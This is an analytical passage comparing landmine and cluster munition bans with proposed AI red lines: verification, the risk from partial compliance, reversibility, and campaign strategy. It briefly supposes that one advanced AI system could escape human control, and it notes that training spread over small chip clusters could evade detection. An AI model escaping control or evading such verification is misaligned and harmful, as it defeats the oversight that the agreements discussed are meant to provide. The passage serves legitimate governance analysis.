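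Detection is only partly possible. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI used public sources to find facilities containing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. But the cooling equipment that reveals a large data centre is much less distinctive at a small one, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could spread training over many clusters of 5,000 chips. It recommends tracking the chips from the factory instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds inspections, security cameras and satellite images. Bellingcat identified the mines near Shiraz from photographs and video alone, but most of these methods need a government's cooperation.

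On these ratings, a ban on AI launch authority would have the best chance of American restraint, but outsiders could not confirm that restraint. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has the most active campaign but fully meets none of the conditions. A training limit depends heavily on there being few producers, and that advantage will shrink if training becomes cheaper.

### Gradual harm and a single breach

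Each mine does harm separately, so a ban that prevents 90 percent of mine-laying prevents about 90 percent of the injuries, provided the remaining mines are no more dangerous than the ones it prevented. The share of states that join a ban is a poor guide to how much mine-laying it prevents. About 82 percent of states belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, but heavy users such as Russia are outside it.

Partial successes against mines also add up. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners by the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, reports that 94 treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and 32 have finished clearing their land. It advises campaigners to present each small step as an achievement in itself. That advice is sound for mines, because a cleared field in Mozambique stays safe even if an army mines another one in Ukraine.

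The same advice could mislead people about a practice if the first breach might cause a catastrophe. In that case, how much partial compliance helps depends on how dangerous each breach is. Suppose ten developers would cross a line without a rule, and only one would with it. The figures below are illustrative, and assume that one breach does not make another more or less likely to end in disaster.

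| Chance that a single breach causes a catastrophe | Overall risk with ten breaches | Overall risk with one breach | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.6 percent | 1 percent | 90 percent |
| 10 percent | 65 percent | 10 percent | 85 percent |
| 50 percent | 99.9 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | None |

Ninety percent compliance with an AI red line is almost useless only if a single breach is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If each breach carries a small chance of one, that level of compliance prevents about as large a share of the expected harm as it would under a mine ban. The remaining risk could still be intolerable, because a 1 percent chance of killing millions of people is much worse than a few more minefields.

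The three AI limits fall in different places on this scale. Autonomous weapons would mostly do gradual harm, so a treaty without the United States could still save many lives. According to Anews, the UN human rights office also warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. An AI system with launch authority might not malfunction in a given year, but the risk would return every year it stayed on. For training, people disagree about how large the risk is. Someone who thinks one advanced system could escape human control will see little value in a limit that a single major developer ignores, while someone who mainly fears more cyberattacks will value partial compliance.

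American restraint on transfers gave way in wartime. For mines, this removed some protection after decades of benefit. A nuclear launch rule that failed in the same way would fail during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

This difference may explain why writers on AI choose different precedents. Those who write about limits on computing power tend to prefer treaties with inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons regimes the strongest models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars have also borrowed from civil aviation, climate science and financial regulation. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward precedent for a danger that one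 secret project could cause, because in 2001 major powers blocked a protocol to verify compliance with it, as Wan and colleagues note.

Inspections have become harder to obtain. Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that countries need early agreements against secrecy, or they may be unable to trust one another not to run hidden AI projects. The mine ban did not need such trust because a member that kept a few thousand mines would not have endangered the whole world.

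### How quickly a state could return to a forbidden practice

Closed production lines did not slow the delivery of mines to Ukraine in 2024, because the United States had kept a large stock. The closed lines are a bigger obstacle to a permanent supply, since the mines are ageing and replacing them requires a new design, a budget and a manufacturer.

AI practices face fewer of these physical obstacles. Natalie Nunn, a specialist in the law of war, writes in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) that deminers can map and clear a minefield, but targeting methods spread through software, military doctrine and purchasing, and are much harder to remove. Rosert and Sauer describe autonomy as a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. An army that gave up autonomous attacks but kept its drones might therefore need only a software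 update to resume the attacks. Retraining and testing would take longer, though an army at war might skip much of that.

A country could also quickly return launch authority to AI if the necessary connections were already in place for advice and early warning. Safety tests and officers who did not trust the system would slow the change, but these are weaker obstacles than the lack of a munitions factory. Other countries might not learn of the change until something went wrong.

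For training, the main delay would come from hardware. Finke considers a country outside an agreement that obtains enough chips and begins building a data centre to overtake the members. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt data centre would take twelve. Finke therefore recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving, two months less than the Mine Ban Treaty requires. That period would let members respond to a newcomer, but a member already using such data centres for permitted work could start a larger training run as soon as its notice expired.

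An AI limit would need a deliberate substitute for the closed factory. Finke mentions proposals for states to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt its use, but assumes no such system exists. Without one, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and the American record suggests that reputation would not be enough during a war. A law would be slower to reverse than a president's policy, although Biden's waiver for cluster munitions shows how an emergency clause can weaken it. Governments could also delete forbidden AI systems, much as they destroyed mines, but a single hidden copy would restore the whole stock.

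The case for acting early is strong. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites the laser ban and warns that the risks of autonomous weapons will be far harder to contain once the weapons are widely deployed. Rosert and Sauer note that the Harpy, a weapon that circles until it finds a target, already selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It is therefore partly too late for a purely preventive ban.

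### Rosert and Sauer's criticism of the mine model

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer support legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, and Sauer belongs to one of the groups that helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. But they argue that the campaign's leaders relied too heavily on arguments and a type of treaty that had worked against mines and cluster munitions, although autonomy is a different kind of problem. An army knows which objects to destroy under a landmine ban, but not under a ban on killer robots, because the same drone may be under close human control in the morning and choose its own targets in the afternoon.

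Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, also object to the campaign's emphasis on machines that cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because this argument makes the weapons acceptable once they can. The American record supports their concern, though they do not draw on it for this point. American officials answered objections to landmines with timers and objections to cluster munitions with promises of lower dud rates. An objection to inaccurate machines would invite the same kind of answer, and AI systems are improving much faster than fuzes did.

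Rosert and Sauer recommend three changes:

- Campaigners should argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.
- A treaty should require meaningful human control over attacks, so that negotiators need not define a prohibited category of weapon.
- Supporters should press the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to decide by majority vote, which its text does not forbid, before they take the issue elsewhere.

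The argument from dignity is harder to defeat with better engineering, but it may be too abstract to win broad support. The same objection applies to mines, yet campaigners won support for banning them by showing injured civilians. Rosert and Sauer expect the public to react strongly to the dignity argument, and cite polls published by the campaign against autonomous weapons in which people who opposed the weapons did so mainly on moral grounds.

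Most replies to Rosert and Sauer's position concern the choice of forum. Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that major military powers would keep using consensus to block a treaty, and recommended a separate process like those for mines and cluster munitions. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, agrees with Rosert and Sauer that the campaign has struggled to explain what exactly is wrong with the weapons. But in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, written for World Politics Review after the failed 2021 review conference, she argues that campaigners had always used the Geneva talks to recruit friendly governments for a treaty elsewhere. She predicted that governments would meet again about a treaty within five years and outside Geneva, but in November 2026 they were still negotiating in Geneva.

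Carpenter also says that the earlier bans dramatically changed the behaviour of states that never signed. This overstates the effect on the United States, since much of its restraint on mines came before the treaty. Writing in Just Security (2023), Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School and Human Rights Watch similarly credited stigma with the near absence of American cluster munition use since 2003. She also noted that NATO states had refused to send the weapons to Ukraine, but Biden agreed to send them a few weeks after her article appeared.

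Her case for the Oslo Process does not depend on that claim. Governments that joined committed to a common goal and a deadline, could vote if they failed to agree, and admitted campaigners and survivors to the talks. Wan and colleagues recommend the same method for autonomous weapons. They accept that the resulting treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but expect its standards to spread.

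Growing support for regulation since 2020 has answered part of Rosert and Sauer's objection to leaving the Geneva forum. Only 30 states supported a ban then, and Rosert and Sauer thought a campaign needed about a third of all states, including influential ones, before a norm would spread. By 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of binding rules. A separate treaty would still need a government willing to host and pay for the negotiations, as Canada did for mines. Majority voting in Geneva remains unlikely in practice. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments in August that they had a procedural option if consensus failed, but in November the governments accepted a mandate that keeps the consensus rule.

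Recent writing has moved closer to Rosert and Sauer's view of what a treaty should contain, though not of where it should be negotiated. Nunn, in an article for the Lieber Institute, favours leaving the consensus process if necessary, but wants rules that govern what a system may do, whatever its makers call it. Blanchard thinks that framing the choice as a ban or nothing has hidden other options, including political declarations and gradual steps. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (2026), from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, treats the mine ban as an essential case to study but warns that AI differs in its civilian uses and its speed.

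### Firms, engineers and allies before the state

Companies, investors, engineers and allies may respond to a stigma before a government does. Motorola, for example, renounced making mine parts in 1996, while the American government was still defending its mines. The United States depends on all of these groups for military AI, so this is the most hopeful way to apply the record.

Engineers could matter more for AI red lines than they did for landmines. Rosert and Sauer report that tens of thousands of experts and public figures in technology and business have signed open letters supporting the campaign's goals. Nothing comparable is known among the makers of mine components. People who can build advanced AI systems are also scarcer and can easily find other work, so a refusal by many of them could slow a project. But signing a letter is easy and does not show that an engineer would resign.

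Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence, because the company accepted a real loss, unlike most of the firms that gave up mines and cluster bombs. But OpenAI was ready to make its own agreement, and one company's refusal has limited effect when a competitor can take its place. Anthropic also objects to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current systems are unreliable, and Rosert and Sauer expect better technology to remove objections of that kind.

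Investor pressure is harder to assess, because even in Textron's case lost sales explain more than the protests do. An AI company might be more sensitive to this pressure than a mine contractor, since it sells to the public and foreign governments as well as the Pentagon, but it might equally decide that military contracts are worth the criticism.

Allied governments have not yet created the pressure that the mine and cluster treaties did. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions' rules do not closely match the international debate on red lines, which mostly concerns dangerous capabilities. Proposals in that debate would require developers to prove before release that a model lacks those capabilities. The campaign against mines shifted the burden of proof in a similar way, but mines had already harmed people.

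If allies adopted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, they would probably face the problem that produced Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Their forces would need to know whether they could share targets, bases and data with American units that used the prohibited functions. The United States might agree to switch those functions off in joint operations, as it moved its cluster shells out of Norway. But switching the software back on might take only minutes, far less than the years needed to replace a destroyed stockpile.
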